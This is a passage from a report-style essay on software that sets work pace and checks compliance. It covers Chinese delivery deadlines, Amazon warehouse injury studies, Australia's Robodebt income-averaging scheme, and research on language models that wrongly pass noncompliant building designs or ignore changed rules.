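Vehicles and roads also matter. China limited electric scooters to 25 kilometres an hour from April 2019, but none of the more than 30 riders *Renwu* interviewed had a scooter that complied. A traffic officer in Shenzhen blamed both competition between the platforms and a shortage of scooter lanes. To isolate the effect of deadlines, a study would have to compare riders with similar pay, vehicles and routes but different time limits. This might be possible, for example, if a platform tightened its limits in some districts before others.

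### Corrections from outside the platforms in China

In July 2021, seven Chinese government agencies told delivery platforms to relax their deadlines and to guarantee riders insurance and an income above the minimum wage. The former station manager said the time limits had begun to shrink at least four years earlier. Meituan published its timing rules that September. It also planned to allow for delays at restaurants and began to replace a single arrival time with a time window, as Euronews (2021) reported. But in November 2021, more than a dozen riders told Seow and Zhang that little had changed.

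China then adopted general rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. According to the Zhengzhou Evening News (2025), one purpose of the rules is to prevent platforms from cutting delivery times so much that violations and accidents rise. This is close to an explicit safety constraint on the dispatch software. The *Legal Daily* reporter watched the 50-minute delivery run eight months after the rules took effect, so at least some riders were still breaking traffic laws to meet their deadlines.

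At the end of August 2025, Meituan announced that it would abolish fines for late deliveries by the end of the year, according to Dao Insights' *Why did Meituan go viral for ditching late delivery fines for riders*. The retailer JD.com was trying to attract riders to its new delivery service at the time, so competition for labour may have influenced the decision as much as regulation did. Ending the fines reduces the penalty for being late, but it doesn't by itself change how the software calculates the deadline.

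The other change corrects the system's data, which had left out the time riders are legally required to wait at red lights. Sixth Tone describes a Meituan feature that records this waiting time and extends the order's deadline by the same amount. Previously, riders could gain time against the deadline by running the light. They are still paid by the order, however, so a rider who runs a light is free sooner for the next order.

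### European and international rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires human oversight of the software. Platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. The staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override its decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. If they find that the system's decisions have violated workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a repeat, such as changing the system or shutting it down. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. These provisions give someone the job of revising a bad rule, a role that is often missing according to the fifth prediction.

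Reviewing individual decisions would probably miss a self-tightening deadline, because each deadline allows more time than previous riders took. Article 12 is better suited to the problem because it requires platforms to assess the risk that their automated systems will cause accidents or psychological strain, and to take preventive measures. Platforms also may not use these systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers or endangers their health. The article does not define "undue pressure", so courts and labour inspectors will have to decide when a deadline is too short.

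Article 12 also covers fewer people than the rules on human oversight. It protects "platform workers", defined in the directive as people who have an employment relationship or whom the law treats as having one. A genuinely self-employed rider may ask for an explanation of a decision, but the safety provisions don't cover them. The directive partly makes up for this by presuming employment where the facts show direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise. Countries must also give riders who work through intermediaries the same protection as those with a direct contract.

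EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) reported the next day that four had met the deadline and 23 had missed it. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the countries with laws in place and said about half of the rest were still debating theirs. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

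Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, asked the government for a draft bill and suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracted labour there. China's experience gives their view some support, since a labour-hire firm can discipline a rider but does not control the software that sets the deadline.

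In June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, then adopted a global treaty, Convention No. 193, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to The Online Citizen's *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026). The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers platform workers whether or not they count as employees, although a country may exclude limited categories. Countries must act to prevent accidents at work and ensure "responsible use" of automated systems. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions against them, and for a review if the platform withholds pay or closes their account. The convention has no direct equivalent of the European ban on undue pressure.

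The convention will come into force 12 months after two countries have ratified it, so June 2027 at the earliest, and will bind only countries that ratify it. Its most useful provision for riders may be the right to leave a situation they reasonably believe to be an imminent and serious danger, "without suffering undue consequences". During a typhoon in Shanghai in August 2019, a station supervisor banned leave for three days and threatened anyone who stayed away with a double penalty. Under the convention, a rider could refuse to go out in such a storm, and the threat of a penalty would be much harder to defend.

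## Amazon warehouses: software that sets the pace of work

Amazon records injuries inside its own buildings, and its analysts have studied whether fast work causes them, whereas Chinese delivery platforms had little data linking their deadlines to crashes. The company employs more than 740,000 people in over 1,000 US warehouses, where software times many workers and flags the slowest for discipline. Because executives choose the targets, the case is weak evidence about an AI's own judgement but better evidence about what happens when software enforces targets that people set.

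Much of the detail comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, then chaired by Bernie Sanders. Over 18 months, the staff interviewed 135 workers and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos. Amazon supplied no emails and 285 documents, nearly half of which were training materials for first-aid staff. The workers volunteered their stories, so they are not a random sample, and Amazon calls their accounts unverified anecdotes. The internal studies are harder to dismiss because Amazon's own analysts wrote them.

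### How the software measures and enforces pace

In a robotic warehouse, a picker stands at a workstation while wheeled robots bring tall containers of goods, often one straight after another. The picker finds the right item, turns and puts it in a bin. The company uses scanners and workstation logins to measure each worker's speed in several ways.

| Measure | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
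| Rate | Items handled per hour | Workers reported targets of up to 350 for stowing goods, 450 for picking and 600 for heat-sealing small packages |
| Takt time | Average seconds between scans | One worker had to average 13 seconds, another seven |
| Unknown idle time | Time inactive or logged off without an accepted reason | Logged-off time counts once it totals 30 minutes |
| Time off task | Longer idle periods | Starts after an hour of unknown idle time in a shift |

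A target of 600 packages an hour means one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. The 13-second average included any time the worker spent stretching, using the toilet or waiting for someone to fix a machine.

Each week, Amazon compares entry-level workers in its fulfilment centres with others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may receive an automatic write-up, and repeated write-ups lead to dismissal, although Amazon says few workers lose their jobs this way. New workers are exempt for their first 160 hours. In 2020, anyone who worked at more than half the expected rate was also exempt.

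Managers handle idle time, and the process is less automated. One worker who had 48 minutes of idle time explained that he had gone to the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes, mainly for walking across the million-square-foot building, and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

A ranking always has a bottom 5%, so in a building with 200 pickers, ten are in that group every week, even if everyone works 10% faster. Amazon argues that its expectations are achievable because it bases them on each site's actual performance, adjusted for the season. But as with the Chinese delivery deadlines, people who rush to avoid a penalty raise the standard for everyone else. The half-rate exemption limits the harm, though less so if the expected rate rises too.

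### From delivery targets to the picker

At the top of the control structure, Amazon's executives promise customers same-day or next-day delivery. Corporate systems supply productivity goals for each warehouse. Site managers see a dashboard that compares these goals with the day's results, and must explain any shortfall to regional leaders. At several sites, junior managers must also "audit" the slowest workers on every shift, for example by asking them to name their target rate. The junior managers are above the workstation software and robots, which are above the picker.

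Information about speed goes back up the same route within hours. The committee's staff obtained a spreadsheet from one site with thousands of data points from a single day. They describe its figures on items, seconds and cost per unit but mention none on injuries. Injury reports go to first-aid staff, safety teams and the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). A site manager can know by the afternoon that picking is slow, but a back injury from repeated movements may take months to develop.

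### How dangerous are the warehouses?

US employers must record injuries that need more than first aid or that lead to time off, lighter duties or a transfer. The table shows recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers, along with the average for all US warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees.

| Year | Amazon warehouses | Large US warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
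| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

In its published reply to the committee, Amazon rejects the report's premise that speed causes injuries. It argues that injuries should then have risen as deliveries got faster, but its recordable injury rate fell 28% between 2019 and 2023, and its rate of injuries that kept workers off the job for at least a day fell 75%. Amazon attributes faster delivery to keeping goods closer to customers and removing steps from the journey, not to pushing people harder.

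This is a fair objection to any claim that fast delivery must injure workers. But the trend doesn't show whether faster pickers are more likely to get hurt, because delivery speed and picking speed can change separately. Starting in 2019 also makes Amazon's improvement look larger. Its rate that year was 24% higher than in 2017, which implies about 7.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2017 and a fall of only 10% between 2017 and 2023. Almost all of the improvement since 2019 came in 2020. The 75% fall is impressive, but that count leaves out injured workers who move to lighter duties without missing a day.

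The two sides also disagree about which average to compare Amazon with. The committee's staff prefer the average for all warehouses, which was 4.8 in 2023. They put Amazon 31% above the industry average, though Amazon's rate of 6.54 is 36% above 4.8. Amazon prefers the average for large warehouses because the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 employees on average. The staff reply that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses have more than 1,000 employees, and that Amazon employs nearly 80% of everyone who works in US warehouses of that size, so the average for large warehouses largely reflects Amazon's own injuries. When the staff removed Amazon from the national figures, its injury rate was nearly double that of the remaining warehouses every year from 2017 to 2023.

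Removing Amazon is the right way to compare it with other companies, but larger warehouses have consistently higher injury rates, and the "nearly double" figure does not adjust for size. A better test would compare Amazon's large warehouses with those of other companies. The published figures provide only indirect evidence on this. If the 80% of workers at Amazon's sites had 6.54 injuries per 100, the other 20% would need a rate of about 0.8 to bring the average down to 5.4. That is implausibly low, so either Amazon's large sites were probably safer than its overall figure suggests, or the two sets of statistics count injuries differently.

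Amazon also points out that its courier and express delivery operations had 6.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, against an industry average of 9.7. That rate is evidence against calling the whole company uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't cover the warehouses where pickers work.

More recent research suggests that robots change the kind of injuries workers suffer. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes a study that found 77% more non-severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its traditional ones, but fewer severe injuries. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026) that the study appeared in *ILR Review* in April 2025 and found 40% fewer severe injuries. On Reddit, workers described the robotic sites as physically easier but more mentally draining because of the repetition and faster pace.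 Robots may well have taken over some of the most dangerous work, as Amazon claims, but its critics are right about repetitive strain.

Injuries and illnesses in US private industry fell in 2025 for the third year in a row, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025*, and reached their lowest level since 2003, according to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026). These figures cover all private employers, so they do not show whether Amazon's warehouses improved. Because injuries were falling across private industry, a fall in Amazon's rate after 2022 would not by itself be evidence that the company's own measures worked.

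### Project Soteria

In the early months of the pandemic, injury rates at Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. The company had stopped monitoring work rates, suspended discipline for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. It set up Project Soteria to find out why injuries had dropped. Its analysts examined 42 possible factors, using more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks.

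The team found that injuries rose with customer demand, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slow work. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. The team recommended keeping the pause in discipline and giving workers more time off.

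Senior leaders rejected both proposals. According to the team's August 2020 report, the leaders wanted changes that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery. The team then suggested disciplining only the slowest 3%. Amazon used that threshold when it restarted discipline in October 2020, but later went back to 5%.

Soteria's evidence has weaknesses. The pandemic changed many things at once, and an Amazon economist, Austin Nichols, later testified that the team had not properly separated the effects of those changes. Someone who receives a write-up may already be slow because of pain, so the write-up may not have caused the later injury. Time off might reduce the reporting of injuries as well as the injuries themselves, because a sore worker can stay at home without telling anyone.

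A trial at a Washington warehouse in 2021 gave more direct evidence. Pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job had 50% fewer musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints, tendons and nerves). The average picking rate fell from 300 to 260 items an hour at first but ended above 300. The trial covered only one site and lasted about three months. Amazon says it has since introduced some job rotation, though it is unclear whether the trial led to this.

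In 2022 the Soteria team proposed adding a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robotic container reached a worker. Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI's economists and scientists disputed that speed caused injuries and found that faster workers had fewer of them. Workers averaging 250 items an hour had almost half the injury rate of those averaging 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers might have greater "frailty", an intrinsic likelihood of injury. Core AI recommended against testing the longer gaps, and Amazon cancelled the trial.

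The Core AI team acknowledged that its result might have a simpler explanation, which is that injured people slow down. One worker in Pennsylvania told the committee's staff that he had picked 212 items an hour before hurting his shoulder and could manage only 55 afterwards. Core AI could not follow individuals over time, so it could not tell whether the slowness or the injury came first. It also lacked data on target rates, so it could not test whether people get hurt rushing to meet demanding targets.

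A third Amazon team found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic sites in 2022, but little or none in several other parts of the business. The team did not adjust for differences such as how long people had worked there. Together, the studies make it likely that pace contributes to injuries in repetitive work at robotic sites, but they do not establish how much.

Amazon did test one of Core AI's other ideas, holding short safety meetings every two weeks instead of every four for workers in their first six months. The meetings didn't change the pace of the robots, but Amazon concluded that holding them more often reduced musculoskeletal injuries among these workers.

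### Project Elderwand

Around 2021, Amazon's ergonomists asked how many items a picker could handle before the risk to the lower back became too high. In Project Elderwand, they set an upper limit of 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift. Pickers at robotic warehouses averaged 2,398, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000.

The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. The limit would cut the number of items by the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the estimate seems to assume that risk falls in proportion to the number of picks. The team also calculated that each additional 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, cutting 458 items would lower the risk by only about 3% to 4%. Some reduction is plausible, since ergonomists have long linked repetition to strain, but its size is very uncertain.

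Workstations already suggested a 30-second stretch or breathing exercise once an hour. The Elderwand team proposed that the same software that set the work also count each person's picks and stop assigning work when someone was going too fast, so workers could rest without having to fall behind on purpose. The team planned a preliminary test of how this would affect operations and customers, but acknowledged that the test would be too small to measure injuries.

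Amazon says the test showed that the intervention was ineffective. An Amazon witness explained in the Washington case that the program could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work. That was a good reason to reject the program, but the test did not show that fewer picks would leave injuries unchanged. Amazon could have lowered the target rates instead, but it chose other measures, including adjustable workstations at some sites and software that directs workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height. Amazon estimates that the software reduced cumulative forces by an average of 5% on the lower back and 7% on the shoulder.

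### What regulators decided

The strongest support for Amazon comes from a case in Washington State. In 2021 and 2022 the state's labour department issued four citations for unsafe work and accused the company of knowingly putting people at risk. Amazon appealed. After six weeks of testimony from employees, ergonomists and other experts, a judge threw out the citations in 2024, ruling that the department had not established that the pace was hazardous. The judge had also heard the criticisms of Soteria. Amazon says the decision survived a further appeal.

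The ruling deserves considerable weight because both sides could question the witnesses. But it held only that the state failed to prove its case, which is weaker than a finding that the pace was safe. Federal inspectors disagreed and recommended fewer repetitions at several Amazon warehouses. OSHA proposed less than $300,000 in penalties for more than 50 violations over two years, a trivial sum for a company that made $36.9 billion in profit in 2023. Amazon says OSHA also investigated its injury records and found only small clerical errors.

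### A fault in the goal

If pace does contribute to injuries, the most important failure was the choice of goal. Soteria's August 2020 analysis sought the highest work rate that would keep injuries below a threshold. That has the form of a safety constraint, but for pickers the threshold was the current level of injury. The analysts calculated that the rate could rise from 282 to 341 items an hour with no more injuries if Amazon also filled every position, increased unpaid time off more than sixfold and issued many more write-ups. The plan would have used any safety gained from the extra staff and rest to increase speed rather than reduce injuries. The committee's staff saw no evidence that Amazon adopted it.

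The second prediction, that aggregated feedback hides the error, does not explain the decisions of 2020. Senior leaders received an analysis that connected speed and discipline with injuries, and they cited productivity when they refused its proposals, two years before Core AI questioned the methods. Their 2022 decision is harder to judge because their own experts had by then contradicted Soteria. Better injury data might have settled that dispute, but it would not have changed the earlier refusal.

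The fifth prediction doesn't fit well either. Amazon assigned several teams to find safer limits, but the people who could adopt those limits turned them down. The first prediction fits in part. More than two-thirds of Amazon's warehouses had injury rates above the industry average in 2023, which suggests a cause common to many sites. But workers did not simply obey. Some told the committee's staff that they broke one company rule to follow another, skipping ladders or lifting heavy items alone to meet their rates.

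The fourth prediction, that people below stop correcting a bad instruction, fits best. A picker who slows down to lift safely risks a write-up. A junior manager who spares slow workers an audit has to answer for it, and one described the audits as "non-negotiables". Amazon does have other channels for raising problems, including an app for reporting hazards, and says it acted on more than 200,000 pieces of feedback from the app in 2023. Workers can use these channels to get a broken ladder fixed quickly, but lowering the target rate requires approval from higher up.

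*Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, an Amazon announcement (Greenawalt, 2025), describes a newer system, Eluna, as an agentic AI model that helps warehouse operators make decisions. Such a system could detect a rise in back injuries sooner than a site manager with a productivity dashboard. But if it is instructed to prioritize output over preventing injuries, it may still recommend the same pace of work, only more efficiently.

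### How common is such software?

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to the OECD's summary, 90% of managers in the United States said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

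The definition is broad enough to include a simple program that allocates shifts or records working hours, so the survey does not show that 90% of US firms manage people as Amazon does. Tools that punish poor performance were much less common, at 14% across all six countries, compared with 23% for tools that reward good performance. But American firms tended to use many tools together, and more than three-quarters of US managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 types in the survey.

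Managers mostly liked the software, and 60% said it improved their decisions. Yet nearly two-thirds of those who used it had at least one concern. The most common was unclear responsibility for wrong decisions (28%), followed by difficulty understanding the software's reasoning and inadequate protection of workers' health (both 27%). These are impressions rather than measurements of harm, but managers have little obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of tools they find useful. Nearly 90% said their firm had some safeguard, such as guidelines or audits. The survey did not test whether the safeguards work, and Amazon's experience suggests that a study or audit achieves little if leaders can ignore the result.

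### Legal limits on pace

By December 2024, four US states had laws requiring warehouse employers to tell workers about their quotas and the penalties for missing them. California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over quotas in June 2024. Amazon responded that it had no "fixed quotas". This points to a weakness in disclosure laws, which work better for a stable number than for a weekly ranking, because nobody knows in advance what speed will keep a worker out of the bottom 5%. Workers can still use state law to prompt an inspection. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes how union members in New York secured a state investigation of their warehouse.

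A proposed federal law, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, would go further by banning quotas that prevent workers from following safety standards or using the toilet, and by requiring OSHA to write an ergonomics standard. Senator Markey introduced the bill in May 2024 and a bipartisan version that September (Office of Senator Markey, *Senator Markey Statement on Senate HELP Committee Report*, 2024). Neither passed before that Congress ended in January 2025.

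The Australian state of New South Wales has regulated the software more directly. Its February 2026 law covers any "algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform" that a business uses, so it applies to ordinary warehouses as well as to gig platforms of the kind the EU's Platform Work Directive covers. Businesses must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that software allocating work does not endanger workers, according to SafeWork NSW's guide, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* lists excessive workloads, performance metrics and surveillance among the risks they must consider. The law firm Holding Redlich says a business remains responsible even when an algorithm further up the chain allocates the work.

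The law also lets people with workplace entry permits inspect the software if they suspect a violation, after giving between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. An inspection could reveal a harmful target before it has injured enough people to show up in the statistics. But as of April 2026, only the provisions for drafting inspection guidelines were in force. The main duties still needed a government proclamation to take effect, and inspections could not begin until at least a month after SafeWork NSW published the guidelines.

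## Robodebt in Australia: an automated compliance checker with a wrong model

The Australian government used software as a compliance checker, which decides whether conduct or documents meet a rule, whereas Chinese delivery platforms and Amazon used software to direct people's work. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared welfare recipients' tax records with the earnings they had reported and demanded repayment from anyone who appeared to have been overpaid.

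The software did simple arithmetic and used no machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes a public inquiry that described it as "a system of business rules" that was "extremely rigid". The case shows a lot about what happens when one checker applies a wrong assumption to a large population, but such simple software shows little about how a modern AI would judge someone's records.

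### How averaging created false debts

Under Australian law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight. The tax office's records showed only what employers had paid each person over a year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, the process worked like this:

1. The Department of Human Services took a person's employment income for the year from the tax office's data.
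2. It spread that income evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income.
5. If they did not prove it, it demanded repayment.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and lives on benefits from January to June, the second half of the Australian tax year. She correctly reports no earnings during those months.

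| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What she reported | Nothing to report, as she was not on benefits | A$0 |
| What averaging assigned to her | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income she appeared to have hidden | None | A$1,000 |

Over 13 fortnights, she seems to have hidden A$13,000. The resulting debt depends on how quickly her benefit falls as her income rises. In an invented version of the rules, she receives A$500 a fortnight and loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. The software would reclaim A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, even though she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings from July to December, but this doesn't cancel the error because she received no benefits in those months.

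The method works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that such steady income is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Aggregated feedback hid the error, because a yearly total does not show when somebody earned the money, and the correct benefit depended on that timing.

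### Removing human checks

A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), established most of the facts. The Attorney-General's Department wrote a summary of the findings for other officials, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released. Before Robodebt, staff seldom used averaging. When they did, the recipient had usually agreed to it and other evidence suggested a steady income.

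Human Services stopped having staff review each of the 860,000 mismatches it had listed between tax and welfare records. It already had evidence that averaging was unreliable, because when it compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand in 2014, just over 95% differed. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but it was a strong reason to keep a person involved.

The scheme also moved the burden of proof to the recipient. Because it covered income from the 2010–11 tax year onward, a person who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from six years earlier. In the haulage example, drivers and depot managers could catch a bad shift before anyone drove tired. Robodebt relied mainly on recipients to catch errors by replying, and in a 2015 pilot of 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them.

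Unanswered letters made the results look better. Human Services announced that about 80% of the first letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. But the 80% could also include false debts, because the woman in the example would count as a successful detection if she never opened her letter.

The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, but automation was not the only problem. A manual version of the programme, which started in July 2015, a year before the online system, had already greatly increased the use of averaging. In early 2017 the minister for human services required staff to complete a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debts. Adding a person does little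 good if that person has to apply the same wrong rule to the same data.

### Debts, settlements and deaths

*Accountability and justice*, a report that argued for a Royal Commission, estimates that under Robodebt the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Australian Prime Minister's press statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims, possibly because it defines a victim differently.

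The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme also made a net loss of A$565 million, since it cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion.

In 2020 the government settled a class action, decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and promised to refund what people had overpaid. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* values that settlement at A$1.8 billion. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the settlement payments made in 2022 at only about A$112 million, so the larger figure presumably includes the refunds and cancelled debts.

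The claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, about 125,000 people had registered, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. With legal and administrative costs, the settlement could reach the A$548.5 million set out in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The claimants' lawyers expect to make fixed payments by March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

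The harm went beyond money. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme. The Commission linked a third death to a letter sent in 2017 and was confident there had been others. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, could not say how many, and the Commission accepted that reliable figures would be difficult to collect.

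### Why the correction took years

Human Services ran the scheme, but a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for the law on benefits. Both received warnings.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to January 2015 | Social Services' lawyers and policy staff advised that averaging conflicted with the law | Human Services removed the references to averaging from its brief to the minister |
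| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told managers that the process missed information needed to calculate debts | When she wrote to the head of Human Services, the reply did not engage with her concerns |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | Human Services neither appealed nor stopped averaging |
| First half of 2017 | The consultancy PwC prepared a critical report | Human Services never took delivery of it |
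| August 2018 | An outside law firm sent Social Services unfavourable draft advice | Officials never had it finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers warned that a recipient's court case had good prospects | Human Services took five months to ask for the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that averaging did not comply with the law | The minister learned of the opinion five weeks later, and the government announced the end of debts based solely on averaging in November |

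The tribunal ruling shows how a system can correct individual errors without correcting their cause. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, told Human Services to recalculate one recipient's debt from fortnightly pay records. The department had legal powers to obtain these records, so it could have used accurate data all along. It accepted the decision in that case but continued averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish rulings of this kind, so other recipients and even other tribunal members might never hear about them.

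Neither department had a system for working out what such rulings meant for the whole scheme. This fits the fifth prediction, that nobody is responsible for revising the constraint itself. But it is only a partial explanation, because several senior officials had a duty to find out whether averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission concluded that some of them avoided advice they did not want.

Others hid the problem. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior Human Services official had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the proposal. It also found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It cleared the other four people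 it investigated of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme was consistent with the law, and both departments then cited his report to defend the scheme.

Accurate feedback reached people with the power to act, as it did at Amazon, but they had political and professional reasons to keep going, so better software would not have solved the problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended channels for staff to raise concerns, a way to bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials, and a body to audit automated decisions. The audit body is the most promising of these, provided its auditors do not rely on the department under audit for their information.

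### Language models as compliance checkers

A language model can read payslips and letters as well as income totals, so it might notice that somebody had worked for only half the year. It can also read building plans, test reports and safety codes. But this flexibility brings its own errors, and their direction matters.

Robodebt's false debts were false alarms, meaning that the checker reported violations that had not happened. The opposite error is a false pass, where a checker approves something that breaks the rule. If the checker is assessing a building, a false alarm wastes an engineer's time, but a false pass may leave people living in a building that cannot withstand an earthquake.

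*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured false passes in structural design. In the system it describes, a language model proposes changes to a building, such as another wall or a different grade of concrete. A physics engine then calculates how the structure responds to loads and checks the design against wind and earthquake codes. The system keeps revising until the design passes, or until it reaches a limit on attempts or gives up. When the researchers replaced the physics engine's verdict with a language model's and changed nothing else, 58.43% of the accepted designs did not comply with the codes. They conclude that reliable design depends less on a stronger model to propose changes than on a judge which that model cannot influence.

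The 58.43% is the share of accepted designs that were bad, not the share of bad designs that the judge accepted. Repeated attempts may have raised this figure. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 20% of noncompliant designs, and a designer submits five noncompliant versions. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A regulator that lets companies resubmit documents to an AI checker as often as they like would face the same problem.

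The physics engine's checks were also incomplete. When one of the language models proposed designs, 91% of the answers satisfied the engine's checks, but only 61% passed a separate simulation using recorded earthquakes, and 36% passed every final test, including a rule on the proportions of beams. The engine had not applied these extra tests during design. Like Robodebt's software, it enforced only the rules it contained, although its rules were much better.

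### Does the checker use the rule?

A language model can also give the right verdict without relying on the rule. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five open models up to 200 cases in each of 20 areas, including finance, cybersecurity and data protection. They then deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another area, or changed "must" to "must not", without changing the facts of the case.

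| Change to the rule | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Deleted | 5.3% |
| "Must" became "must not" | 7.0% |
| Replaced with an unrelated rule | 8.2% |

The four general-purpose models were still right in 90% to 92% of cases, probably because most cases could be decided from the facts and what the models had learned in training. The models did follow the rule closely in the small group of cases where deleting it turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The researchers also caution that a different rule does not always require a different verdict.

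The result is still worrying for regulators because rules change. If an agency tightens a limit, a checker that relies on familiar patterns may continue to apply the old one while scoring well on routine cases. A misreading could also escape notice if the agency used the same model to draft a rule and check compliance with it. The test used older models, and its cases did not concern physical safety. Newer systems may do better. To find out, an agency only has to repeat the test by altering a rule and seeing whether the verdicts change.

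The fifth model, designed to screen content for safety, was right only 51% of the time. It answered "compliant" in about 98% of cases, so it passed almost every violation. The researchers had adapted it to a task outside its normal use, so the result is a poor measure of the model, but it shows how a checker can fail while raising few alarms. General-purpose models may also tend to answer "compliant", though less strongly. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), a study of design rules in software projects, found that confirming compliance was far easier for models than detecting violations.

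False-alarm rates vary widely with the question being asked. *Two Truths and A Lie* (2026) tested language models on the quality of engineering requirements, which state what a system must do. The models never wrongly flagged a requirement as incorrect, but their median false-alarm rate for conformance was 67%. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference, and an engineer who saw two false alarms for every three sound requirements would soon learn to ignore conformance warnings.

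### Why a false pass is harder to notice

Suppose an AI checker reviews 1,000 building designs, 100 of which break the code. It wrongly approves 10% of the designs that break the code and wrongly rejects 10% of those that comply.

| | Checker flags | Checker passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 designs that break the code | 90 | 10 |
| 900 designs that comply | 90 | 810 |

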